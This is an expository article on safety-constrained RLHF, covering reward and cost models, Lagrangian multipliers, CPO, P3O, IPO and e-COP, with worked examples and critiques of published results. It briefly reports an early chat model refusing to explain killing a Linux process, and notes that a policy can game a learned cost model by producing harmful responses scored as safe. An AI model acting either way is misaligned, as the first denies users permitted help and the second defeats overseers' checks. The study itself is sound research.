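# Applying safety-constrained policy optimisation to reinforcement learning from human feedback: obstacles and proposals

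## What constrained training is and why it was proposed for human feedback

Safety-constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback fine-tunes a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, so that people rate its outputs as highly as possible while the average harm in those outputs stays under a limit the designer sets before training. The approach combines two older techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on scores from a second model fitted to human judgements. Constrained reinforcement learning was developed mostly on simulated robots, which had to reach a goal without exceeding a set amount of unsafe behaviour, such as collisions. The combined method replaces the robot's goal with helpfulness and its unsafe behaviour with harmful content.

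### Training on human comparisons

RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned, from example answers, to reply to questions instead of continuing the text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the recipe set by OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 as canonical. That recipe used roughly 10,000 example answers to teach the question-and-answer format, human comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts. For the comparisons, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and annotators choose the one they prefer.

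A reward model turns these choices into a number. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one score, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

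Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of two points gives it 88%. Engineers fit the reward model by making the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, adding ten points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. This does no harm when the sole aim is a higher score, but it makes setting a limit at a particular score awkward.

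Then comes the reinforcement learning proper. The model in training is known as the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Early systems mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this update. PPO needs an estimate of each action's advantage, A, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from the same point. A further network, the critic, predicts that average. If ρ stands for the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response, PPO maximises

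min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

When ε is 0.2 and a word had a probability of 0.10, clipping stops the training objective from rewarding an increase above 0.12 if the word's advantage is positive, or a decrease below 0.08 if it is negative. This keeps one noisy batch from badly damaging the policy.

Clipping applies to each update separately, so many small updates can still move the policy a long way. RLHF therefore also penalises the policy for its total distance from a frozen reference model π₀, usually a copy of the policy from just before reinforcement learning began. The penalty on a response is β·[log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]. Its average over the policy's own responses is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from π₀, so it is called the KL penalty. This average is large when the policy often writes text that the reference model would rarely write. Lambert lists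 repeated text, switches of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms of a policy that has drifted too far.

### A response as an episode

Reinforcement learning theory divides tasks into episodes, each with a starting state, a series of actions and an end. For a chatbot's answer, researchers usually treat each token (a word or a piece of one) as an action, so a 400-token answer is an episode of 400 actions. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on value estimation for language models, sets out the standard version, in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the chosen token is added to the end of the text. The reward is zero at every step until the response ends, when the whole response is scored.

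One can also treat the whole response as a single action, so that the episode ends after one step. *CPGD* (2025), which proposes a more stable update for language models, defines both versions. The total reward is the same in each, but algorithms differ in how they assign credit. PPO with a critic gives each token its own advantage, while methods that compare whole responses give every token in a response the same advantage.

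Most reinforcement learning uses a discount factor to make later rewards count for less than earlier ones. RLHF nearly always sets this factor to 1, so rewards are not discounted, because the score applies to the whole answer. Lambert thinks discounting may matter again for agents that run code or browse the web, since they make a series of distinct decisions with later consequences. For these agents, an episode is a whole task. An episode can also be a conversation, or the sequence of denoising steps by which a diffusion model turns random noise into a picture.

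### Limits, costs and the multiplier

The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of such a problem together make up a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. Over an episode of H steps, the task is to

maximise E[r₁ + … + r_H] subject to E[c₁ + … + c_H] ≤ d

where E is the average over episodes, c is the cost at each step and d is the limit. For a language model the sums collapse to one reward and one cost per response. With the KL penalty included, the problem takes the form that appears in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026):

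maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

The cost c(x, y) comes from a cost model, a network that engineers fit to human judgements of harm much as they fit the reward model to judgements of helpfulness. A higher cost indicates a more harmful response.

The constraint limits only the average cost of responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) began with a stricter requirement, that every response to every prompt have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this, so the paper limited the expected cost instead. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains the same change by noting that the strict version would have to hold for every response a neural network could produce. A limit on the average is much weaker than the word "constraint" suggests. A limit of 1 allows a hundred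 responses that each have a cost of 1, but it also allows ninety-nine harmless responses with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 100.

To solve the problem, most methods fold the constraint into the objective by way of a Lagrangian, a device from classical optimisation:

L(π, λ) = E[r] − λ·(E[c] − d), with λ ≥ 0

The number λ is the multiplier, the weight on cost. The policy moves to make L large and the multiplier moves to make L small. When the average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive and a larger λ lowers L, so λ goes up. When the cost is below the limit, λ goes down, though never past zero. A primal-dual method alternates between the two moves. A simple rule for the multiplier is

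λ ← max(0, λ + η·(C − d))

where C is the average cost in the latest batch and η is a step size. *SafeDojo* (2026), a training method for robot models, adjusts its multiplier this way.

To illustrate the rule, suppose a prompt has two possible answers. A full answer has reward 4 and cost 3, while a guarded answer, which leaves out the dangerous details, has reward 2 and cost 1. The limit on average cost is 1.5 and the step size is 0.5. The policy step uses only r − λc, because the term λd does not depend on the policy. Assume that the policy gives the favoured answer most of the time, in the shares shown.

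| Round | Multiplier | Full answer, 4 − 3λ | Guarded answer, 2 − λ | Share of full answers | Average cost | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 75% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 5% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

In round 1 the average cost exceeds the limit by 1.0, so the multiplier rises by half that amount. The guarded answer now scores higher, and the policy switches to it. The average cost then falls below the limit, and the multiplier drops by 0.2 a round. When it reaches 0.9, the full answer scores higher again (1.3 against 1.1). The best policy within the limit gives the full answer a quarter of the time, for an average cost of 1.5 and an average reward of 2.5. The corresponding multiplier is 1, where the two answers score the same, and the update rule makes the multiplier oscillate around that value.

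### A limit or a fixed weight

Constrained training is worth having only because the most helpful answer is not always the least harmful. Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other complies with a fuller and better organised answer. Annotators should prefer the compliant response if they judge only helpfulness, and the refusal if they judge only harm. By these standards, a model that refused every request would be perfectly safe but useless. Lambert reproduces a small-scale example of excessive refusal, in which an early chat model declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process on the ground that harming living beings is wrong. He attributes such failures more to the data guidelines and deployment settings of the time than to RLHF as a method. They still show that pressure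 against harm can make a model less helpful, and that someone has to decide how much helpfulness to give up.

The obvious way to decide is to use a fixed weighted sum, in which the engineer picks a weight w and trains the policy to maximise r − w·c. But the right w depends on the scales of the two scores. Suppose that in the invented case a refitted reward model spreads its scores twice as widely, so that the full answer earns 8 and the guarded one 4. At a weight of 1, the two answers used to tie, but now the full answer wins by 5 to 3. The engineer has to discover that the right weight is now 2, whereas an adjustable multiplier would rise to about 2 during training, with the limit still at 1.5. A change in the mix of prompts causes a similar problem, because a weight that keeps harm acceptable on one set of prompts may not do so on another. *SafeDojo* makes this complaint about robot training,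 and adds that a fixed penalty leaves a high-reward course of action attractive even when it breaks the cost budget. For language models, the direct evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 and reported that none did as well as their adjusted multiplier.

Another argument for constraints is accountability. A limit specifies a result, so people who take no part in the training can argue over it beforehand and check it afterwards. A weight only sets an exchange rate between two scores, and how much harm results from it becomes clear only after training. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the limit is in the cost model's units. If engineers refit the cost model and its scale shifts, a limit of 1.5 no longer means the same thing. Constraints save the designer from retuning when the reward scale or the prompts change, but not when the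 cost scale changes. A cost model trained only on pairwise comparisons also has no fixed zero.

The plain weighted sum has advantages that its critics tend to understate. It still needs both a reward model and a cost model, but it removes the multiplier, its starting value, its step size and the back-and-forth in the table above. It can also produce the same policy as constrained training. Suppose a policy maximises r − w·c and has average cost C. If another policy had an average cost no higher than C and earned more reward, it would also have a larger weighted sum, which contradicts the assumption. The first policy is therefore the best available under a limit of C, so maximising the weighted sum with any fixed weight solves the constrained problem for some limit.

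Conversely, every feasible limit generally has a matching weight if the policy can take any distribution over responses. A network of fixed size cannot, so some of the best combinations of reward and cost it can achieve may not maximise any weighted sum. Even when a matching weight exists, it may not determine the policy. In the invented case the matching weight is 1, but every mixture of the two answers has the same weighted sum at that weight, so the right mixture is only one of many that maximise it. The KL penalty removes such ties by making the best distribution for each weight unique.

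On this view the disagreement is largely about how to find the weight. With a plain sum, the engineer trains a policy for each candidate weight and measures the harm at the end, which is expensive for a large model because it takes several full runs. A primal-dual method adjusts the weight, or multiplier, during one run, but it may not find a suitable value reliably. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the theory behind the adjusted multiplier guarantees compliance only for an average over policies, and that nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large model. It proposes a fixed weight on a penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit, whereas a plain weighted sum penalises cost at every level. This proposal still keeps an explicit limit, and the case for stating a limit is stronger than the case for adjusting the multiplier.

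### Where the proposal comes from

In robot control, a policy can earn a high reward while often behaving unsafely. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that unconstrained training in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated control tasks, earned high returns but violated the safety constraints. One family of update rules builds a limit on unsafe behaviour, measured as a "cost", into training. In *e-COP*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), at the University of Southern California and Google DeepMind, present one such rule for episodes of fixed length. They write that its scalability "opens the door" to safety-constrained RLHF for language or diffusion models, but they tested it only in Safety Gym, not on generative models.

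A year before *e-COP*, Dai and colleagues at Peking University had already fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model with a reward model, a cost model and a Lagrange multiplier. They believed this was the first combination of safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats their formulation as the standard constrained objective and takes its harm scores from a cost model that came out of the same project. *e-COP* adds a different candidate for the update rule and a reason to want one, since many of the control methods assume a process that runs forever, whereas a language model's response ends.

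Applying robot control methods to language model responses raises three obstacles, one of which is the length of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost at the thousandth token counts for about 0.00004 times as much as the same cost at the first. Setting the discount factor to 1 removes this discounting, but the algorithm must still identify which of a thousand choices caused the cost. Agnihotri and colleagues warn that discounted methods can favour short-term compliance over the goals of the whole episode when episodes are finite.

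Costs are also sparse. A simulated robot can incur a cost at any step, while a response typically gets a single harm score when it is complete, and serious harm may be rare. If one response in 200 is seriously harmful, about 73% of batches of 64 responses will contain none. The measured cost in those batches is low by chance, so the multiplier falls even though the policy is no safer.

The remaining obstacle is error in the scores. Safety Gym computes its costs from the simulator, but a cost model only estimates human judgement, and training pushes the policy towards responses that the model misjudges. Lambert regards overoptimisation, in which a learned score keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall, as unavoidable in RLHF. A constraint adds another way for this to happen, since a policy can appear to meet the limit by producing harmful responses that the cost model scores as safe.

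## Choosing an update rule: what the robot-control methods offer

An update rule determines how each small change to the policy trades reward against cost. The robot-control methods differ mainly in how heavily they weight cost as the policy nears or passes the limit, and in how much computation each update takes. Both differences matter for a language model, which has billions of parameters and usually receives one harm score per response. This section starts with the older methods because e-COP, which its developers proposed for RLHF, reuses parts of several of them.

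### Computing a step that respects the limit

Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017. CPO treats each update as a small optimisation problem. It replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line estimates, which are accurate only close to the current policy. For that reason it also confines the step to a trust region, the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current one is small. If Δ is the change in the network's parameters, CPO solves

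maximise g·Δ subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ Δ·HΔ ≤ δ

Here g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, meaning the rates at which each rises as the parameters change. The number c is the current average cost minus the limit, and δ sets the size of the trust region. H is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction.

Suppose a policy has only two parameters and the trust region allows any step of length 1 or less. Reward rises by 4 per unit of the first parameter and by 3 per unit of the second. Cost rises by 1 per unit of the first and does not depend on the second. Without the cost limit, the best step is (0.8, 0.6), which gains 5 units of reward and adds 0.8 to the cost. If the average cost is 1.2 and the limit is 1.5, the step can add at most 0.3. CPO therefore takes the step (0.3, 0.95), which gains about 4.1 and, according to the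 straight-line estimates, brings the cost exactly to the limit.

CPO has a separate recovery step for a policy that is too far over the limit. If the average cost in the example is 3, no step inside the trust region can bring it down to the limit of 1.5. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that lowers cost fastest, which here is (−1, 0). Cost falls to 2 and reward falls by 4. One more step can now reach the limit, so the next update can take reward into account again.

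Because the estimates can be wrong, CPO checks each proposed step against the collected data and shrinks the step if it breaks a condition. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the e-COP work, lists typical settings for CPO and related methods, in which each retry multiplies the step by 0.75 and there are at most ten retries.

CPO also comes with a guarantee, but the guarantee depends on discounting. As Agnihotri restates it, the improvement in discounted reward from an old policy to a new one is at least

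1/(1 − γ) · E[A − (2γε/(1 − γ))·TV]

where γ is the discount factor, A is the advantage under the old policy, ε is the largest average advantage the new policy has in any state, and TV is half the total difference in action probabilities. With γ at 0.99 the factor in front of TV is 198ε, and with γ at 0.999 it is about 2,000ε. At 1, the usual setting in RLHF, the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing. One can still run CPO on a language model, but this proof no longer supports it.

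### What a trust region costs at scale

Agnihotri and colleagues object that CPO and similar methods invert the Fisher matrix H at every update. Inverting H explicitly would be impossible for a large model: with seven billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries and fill roughly 98 exabytes at two bytes each. In practice, trust-region methods never build H. They need only its product with a given vector v, which software can compute by differentiating the KL divergence once, taking the dot product with v, and differentiating again.

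The conjugate-gradient method uses such products to solve Hx = g. It starts with a guess for x and improves it with one product per round. Agnihotri caps the rounds at ten. CPO must solve one system for the reward gradient and another for the cost gradient, so an update can take twenty products. Each product takes at least as much computation as an ordinary gradient, because it involves a further pass of differentiation through the network. PPO could update the parameters about twenty times with the same computation.

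The conjugate gradient method also needs a lot of memory. It stores about four vectors at a time (the guess, the remaining error, the search direction and the latest product), each with one number per parameter. For a model with seven billion parameters, each vector takes 28 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, so the four take about 112 gigabytes. Engineers could spread these over several accelerators, so the method is still feasible at this scale. Experiments on small robot controllers cannot show whether ten rounds give a useful answer in billions of dimensions.

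First-order methods avoid the problem by using only ordinary gradients. FOCOPS, which Zhang, Vuong and Ross published in 2020, first works out what the best policy near the current one would be if the network could represent any policy. This ideal policy multiplies the current probability of each action by a factor proportional to exp((A − νA_C)/τ), where A and A_C are the action's reward and cost advantages, ν is a multiplier and τ controls how far the policy moves. FOCOPS then trains the network towards the ideal policy by gradient descent.

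### Adding the cost to PPO

Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym in 2019, and a benchmark that included PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. In a navigation task that Agnihotri and colleagues adapted from Safety Gym, a point-like robot or a small car earns reward for approaching a target and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it hits a hazard or a pillar.

PPO with a multiplier needs few changes to ordinary PPO. A second critic predicts future cost, which gives each action a cost advantage A_C. The update then replaces the reward advantage A with A − λA_C, where λ is the multiplier. For example, if an action has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.4, its combined advantage is 0.1 when λ is 1, so the update makes the action more likely, but −0.3 when λ is 2, so the update makes it less likely. Implementations usually divide the combined advantage by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier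 does not make the updates larger.

This method's weakness is that it oscillates, as the two-answer example in the previous section showed. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel explained the oscillation in 2020 using ideas from control engineering. The plain rule adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control, and a running sum responds late. Suppose the limit is 1.5 and the average cost in three successive batches is 3.5, 2.5 and 1.6. With a step size of 0.5 and a start at zero, the multiplier goes to 1.0, then 1.5, then 1.55. The multiplier is highest when the cost has almost fallen to the limit, so the cost keeps falling to well below the limit.

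Their remedy was a PID controller, which adds a term proportional to the current violation and a term that responds to rising cost. If the multiplier were 0.1 times the summed violations plus 0.5 times the current one, it would be 1.2, 0.8 and 0.36 for the same three batches, falling as the policy approaches the limit. The drawback is that the engineer has to tune three coefficients instead of the plain rule's single step size.

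Penalty methods don't use an adjustable multiplier. P3O, from 2022, adds a fixed penalty κ for each unit of estimated cost above the limit. If κ is larger than the multiplier that the constrained problem would need, the penalty and the constraint lead to the same best policy. In the two-answer example that multiplier was 1. With a penalty of 0.8, the policy would give only full answers and exceed the limit, while any penalty above 1 would keep it at the right mixture. Engineers don't know the required value before training, so they are tempted to choose a very large one. Agnihotri and colleagues warn that large penalty factors magnify estimation errors. With κ at 20, moving towards full answers improves the objective at a rate of 2 just below the limit and worsens it at a rate of 38 just above it, so a small error in the measured cost can reverse the update and make it 19 times as large.

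Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) adds log(d − C)/t to the objective, where C is the average cost, d is its limit and t is a constant. The logarithm falls without bound as C rises towards d, which keeps the policy within the limit, but it is undefined when C exceeds d. Agnihotri and colleagues note that IPO therefore needs every intermediate policy to satisfy the constraint, which they consider unachievable in practice. In RLHF this may be a problem from the start, because people often want constrained training when the initial model is too harmful.

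### How e-COP works

Agnihotri and colleagues begin with an identity that relates two policies over an episode of H steps:

J(π) − J(π′) = Σₕ E_π[A′ₕ(sₕ, aₕ)]

J is the expected total reward, and A′ₕ is the advantage of an action at step h, measured relative to the old policy π′. The average runs over the states and actions of the new policy π. The proof starts at the first step, where the difference between the two policies' totals equals the average advantage of the new policy's first action plus the difference from the second step onwards. Repeating the argument to the end of the episode leaves only a sum of advantages. If the old policy earns 5 on average, and the new policy's two actions have average advantages of 1 and −0.4, the new policy earns 5.6 on average. The identity also holds for cost and has no discount factor.

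Using e-COP's exact identity for training would require knowing which states the new policy will visit. e-COP instead uses the states that the old policy visited and corrects the action probabilities with the ratio ρ, as PPO does. This works only while the two policies remain similar, and small differences accumulate over a long episode. If each action has a 1% chance of differing, there is an 87% chance that the two policies will have chosen different actions at least once by step 200. PPO relies on the same approximation, so e-COP is neither better nor worse in this respect, despite its exact identity.

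The substitution gives an estimate of how far the new policy will be over the limit:

Ψ = Σₕ E[ρA_C] + C_old − d

A P3O-style penalty would charge for Ψ only when it is positive. Agnihotri and colleagues observe that policies behave erratically near such a boundary, and they smooth it with a quadratic damping term. They turn the inequality into an equation by adding a non-negative slack variable x, so that w = Ψ + x should be zero, and they penalise λw + (μ/2)w², where μ is the damping factor. Choosing the best x for each policy removes it from the formula and leaves

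(μ/2)·[max(0, Ψ + λ/μ)² − λ²/μ²]

Optimisation textbooks call this an augmented Lagrangian. Differentiating it gives a weight on cost of max(0, λ + μΨ). With a multiplier λ of 1 and a damping factor μ of 5, the penalty starts when the estimated cost is 0.2 below the limit and grows steadily as the cost rises. The μΨ term acts like the proportional term in a PID controller. The table compares the weights that different rules put on cost, with κ = 2 for P3O and t = 20 for IPO.

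| Rule | 0.5 below limit | 0.1 below | 0.05 below | 0.05 above | 0.5 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a multiplier of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| IPO | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | undefined | undefined |
| e-COP's damped multiplier | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 3.5 |

Between updates of the policy, e-COP changes the multiplier by μ times the value of Ψ for the old policy compared with itself. In that case the advantages average to zero, and the rule becomes

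λ ← max(0, λ + μ(C_old − d))

This is the ordinary multiplier rule with the damping factor as its step size. Agnihotri and colleagues describe the step as removing the dependency on the multiplier, but e-COP still alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier, as any primal-dual method does. e-COP also gives each time step its own multiplier, but the formula does not depend on the time step, so multipliers that start equal stay equal.

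The final loss that they print contains two apparent mistakes. One is a minus sign in front of the clipped cost term, where their earlier formulas and their proofs have a plus. If an action has a cost advantage of 2 and the new policy makes it 10% more likely, the term should rise to 2.2, but in the printed version it falls to −2.2, so training would favour costly actions. Agnihotri repeats the minus sign. The reported costs stay close to their limits, which suggests that the mistake is in the text and not in the code. The other problem is that the loss contains the term λ·max(0, Ψ) as well as the quadratic expression, which already includes λΨ when multiplied out. The weight on cost would then jump from λ to 2λ at the limit, bringing back some of the abruptness that damping was meant to remove. A loss consistent with the derivation is

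minimise −Σₕ E[min(ρA, clip(ρ)A)] + (μ/2)·[max(0, Ψ̂ + λ/μ)² − λ²/μ²]

where Ψ̂ = Σₕ E[max(ρA_C, clip(ρ)A_C)] + C_old − d

and clip(ρ) is PPO's clipped ratio. The cost term takes the larger of its two values because the cautious estimate of a cost is the higher one.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove that this kind of penalty has the same solutions as the constrained problem if μ and λ are both large enough. They do not know in advance how large μ must be, and too large a value hurts performance, so e-COP adapts it. With a single constraint, e-COP adds up the excess cost once for every time step and, if the sum is at least λ/μ, multiplies μ by a fixed factor above 1, up to a ceiling. With 200 time steps, a multiplier λ of 1 and a damping factor μ of 5, an excess of 0.001 is enough to trigger an increase. When λ is zero, the printed condition holds even for a policy well inside its limit. Since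 no rule lowers μ, μ will probably spend much of a run at the ceiling.

The policy update runs backwards through the episode. e-COP starts at the last time step and takes one gradient step on the loss for that time step alone. It then moves back one time step and takes a gradient step on the loss for the last two, and so on until the loss covers the whole episode. A 200-step episode therefore needs 200 sequential gradient steps. The update works backwards because the best policy for a finite episode depends on how much time is left, so the theory gives every time step its own policy. Yet Agnihotri and colleagues remark that their identity does not require working backwards, and call this "somewhat surprising".

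### How it performed on control tasks

The eight test tasks came from Safety Gym and related collections. In some, a simulated robot runs, circles or reaches for a goal, while in Grid and Bottleneck the policy controls traffic. Each run lasted 500 episodes of 200 steps, and each result is an average over five runs. The policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 16 to 32 units. Agnihotri and colleagues gave each rival method the discount factor that worked best for it. The table lists average reward, with average cost in brackets.

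| Task | Limit | e-COP | FOCOPS | PPO with multiplier | P3O | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 20 | 1653 (17.3) | 1734 (19.7) | 1431 (18.8) | 1669 (20.1) | 1465 (18.5) |
| PointCircle | 10 | 111 (9.8) | 82 (10.0) | 57 (9.8) | 89 (9.9) | 65 (9.5) |
| AntCircle | 10 | 199 (9.8) | 162 (9.9) | 134 (9.6) | 183 (9.8) | 127 (10.1) |
| PointReach | 25 | 82 (24.5) | 65 (24.8) | 46 (25.1) | 76 (26.3) | 89 (33.3) |
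| AntReach | 25 | 71 (24.2) | 48 (25.1) | 54 (21.9) | 74 (24.8) | 102 (35.1) |
| Grid | 75 | 258 (71.3) | 215 (76.6) | 276 (71.8) | 202 (79.3) | 178 (69.3) |
| Bottleneck | 50 | 345 (49.7) | 251 (46.6) | 298 (41.4) | 291 (45.3) | 388 (54.3) |
| Navigation | 10 and 25 | 218 (9.6 and 23.7) | not tested | 175 (9.9 and 22.3) | 154 (9.9 and 24.5) | not tested |

e-COP kept its average cost within the limit on every task, and on five of the eight it earned more than any other method that did so. FOCOPS beat it on Humanoid, P3O on AntReach and PPO with a multiplier on Grid, all within the limit. CPO earned the most on both Reach tasks and on Bottleneck, but only by exceeding the limit, by 40% in the case of AntReach.

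Five runs leave considerable uncertainty. Among the tasks e-COP won, its 95% interval overlaps with that of its closest rival within the cost limit on AntCircle, PointReach and Bottleneck, but not on PointCircle or Navigation. Among those it lost, the intervals overlap on AntReach and Grid, but not on Humanoid. It is also less certain that e-COP met the cost limit than the averages suggest. On Grid, its average cost of 71.3 is below the limit of 75, but the interval is plus or minus 26.9.

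The results also cover PPO with a multiplier, the approach language-model researchers adopted. In Agnihotri and colleagues' table, it exceeded a limit only once, by 0.1 on PointReach, although they write that optimising the Lagrangian often satisfies constraints poorly. Its shortcoming was lower reward, sometimes much lower, as on PointCircle.

It is hard to tell which part of e-COP accounts for its performance, because only the damping factor was varied, on PointCircle and AntReach with a limit of 20. With a fixed factor of 5 or 10, e-COP got less reward than P3O on both tasks. With an adaptive factor starting at 10, it got slightly more, 165 against 162 on PointCircle and 65 against 61 on AntReach. Two of the PointCircle costs in this comparison exactly match Humanoid costs from the main results, including the intervals, which may be a copying error.

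APPO (augmented PPO, from 2023) is a useful comparison because it also adds a quadratic term to PPO's Lagrangian. e-COP achieved higher reward than APPO on all eight tasks, so its advantage may come from the backward loop, the lack of discounting or better tuning. No experiment separates these. The team did not test the PID-controlled multiplier, saying that earlier benchmarks had found it weaker than the methods they included. It would have been the most relevant comparison for their claim of smoother training, since Stooke and colleagues designed it to stop the same oscillation.

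The networks were also too small to test whether e-COP scales better than CPO. A Circle policy with nine inputs, two outputs and two layers of 32 units has about 1,400 parameters. Its Fisher matrix would have two million entries and fit easily in a phone's memory. The paper bases its claim that e-COP is more scalable on the form of the algorithm and reports no running times.

### What carries over to language models

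The backward loop in e-COP would be too slow for training language models. A response of 2,000 tokens would need 2,000 gradient steps in sequence for each batch, whereas PPO often makes about four passes over a batch. If each pass is one gradient step and takes ten seconds, PPO finishes in 40 seconds and e-COP in about five and a half hours. The loop would be less of a burden for an image diffusion model with 50 denoising steps.

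Combining the 2,000 losses into one would save the time but distort the training. The last token appears in every loss and the first token in only one, so the sum gives the last token 2,000 times the weight of the first. The opening words of a response, which often determine whether the model refuses or complies, would get the least weight. Running the full loop with one shared network causes much the same imbalance, though clipping limits it.

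Language models do not need the loop. It is there because a policy for a finite episode must take the current time step into account, which a robot's sensor readings may not reveal. A language model conditions on everything it has written so far, including the number of tokens, so a single network can already behave differently at token 10 and token 1,000. Minimising the loss for the whole episode is therefore enough. Without the loop, the method is PPO with a damped multiplier and, as is already usual in RLHF, no discounting.

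Keeping the damping term adds only a few scalar operations to each update, but it may work less well with sparse harm scores than with robots that incur costs at many steps. In the earlier case of one seriously harmful response in 200, if each harmful response has a cost of 100 and the rest have none, the true average cost is 0.5. With the limit also set at 0.5 and a damping factor of 5, the multiplier falls by up to 2.5 after a batch of 64 with no harmful response and rises by 5.3 after a batch with one. A smaller factor or an average over many batches would reduce these swings but slow the response to real violations.

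Agnihotri still describes e-COP as a viable candidate for safety-constrained RLHF, but tests it only on the same control tasks. For its generative models, the thesis instead uses MOPO, a preference-based method, for language and PSPL, a sampling method, for images.

Language-model researchers mostly adopted PPO with a multiplier, starting with Dai and colleagues. Later work has attached multipliers to GRPO, an update that compares several responses to the same prompt and needs no critic. Convenience probably explains much of this choice. RLHF teams already had PPO running on large models, and adding a multiplier let them keep their sampling, clipping and KL penalty. They had to add a cost model, a cost critic and one number to adjust, whereas CPO would have required them to replace the optimiser. They could add e-COP's damping to the same system by replacing λ, the weight on cost, with max(0,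 λ + μ(C − d)).

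## Turning human judgements into a cost and a limit

A robot simulator can count collisions, but no such counter exists for harmful text. Someone has to decide what counts as harm, collect judgements, fit a cost model to them and choose a limit in whatever units the model produces. These decisions determine how much harm a policy can do while staying within its limit.

### What the annotators judged

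Dai and colleagues collected judgements in two stages. An annotator first read a prompt with one response and checked the response against 14 categories of harm. The categories include violence, child abuse, privacy violations and financial crime, but also lying, offensive language and controversial political topics. The annotator labelled a response "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. The annotator then compared two responses to the same prompt and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each prompt had three to six responses, giving 3 to 15 pairs.

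Annotators rank the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for safety, because a single question about which response is better leaves each annotator to decide how much harm a helpful answer may do. When Dai and colleagues asked for one combined judgement, annotators agreed 61.65% of the time. With separate questions, they agreed 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, so the separate judgements are still noisy.

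The research team also inspected a tenth of the work. Its agreement with the annotators was at least 90% when they judged harm and helpfulness separately and below 80% when they judged the two together. That gap is hard to interpret because the team accepted a batch of separate judgements only if agreement reached 90%. The team had also selected its 70 annotators from about 200 candidates by testing them against its own answers, and it wrote two guides because annotators found the distinction between harm and helpfulness hard to grasp. The labels therefore largely reflect the team's idea of harm.

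### From labels to a cost

The cost model is a copy of LLaMA-7B, a language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For each pair of responses, Dai and colleagues minimise

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

where C₁ is the cost of the response that annotators ranked as more harmful and C₂ is the cost of the other. The sign s is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The pairwise term, −log σ(C₁ − C₂), is the Bradley–Terry loss already familiar from reward models. The other two terms classify the responses. They are small when unsafe responses have positive costs and safe responses have negative costs.

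Suppose an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of −1. The pairwise term is 0.05 and the classification terms are 0.13 and 0.31, for a total loss of 0.49. If the model added 10 to both costs, the pairwise term would still be 0.05, but the safe response would have a cost of 9 and the total loss would rise to about 9.05. The classification terms thus prevent the model from shifting every cost by the same amount without changing the loss, and they fix zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

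Dai and colleagues justify this by imagining, for each prompt, a response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, with a cost of zero. Labelling a response unsafe is then the same as ranking it more harmful than the imaginary one. On this reading, σ(C) is the probability that an annotator would label the response unsafe. A cost of 0 corresponds to 50%, a cost of −3 to 4.7% and a cost of 4 to 98%.

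The cost therefore reflects confidence that a response is unsafe more than how harmful it is. Annotators compared only responses to the same prompt, so the data contain no direct comparison between, say, instructions for a weapon and an offensive joke. Only the safe and unsafe labels relate responses to different prompts, and they don't record degrees of harm. A response with a cost of 8 is more likely to be labelled unsafe than one with a cost of 4, but it need not be twice as harmful.

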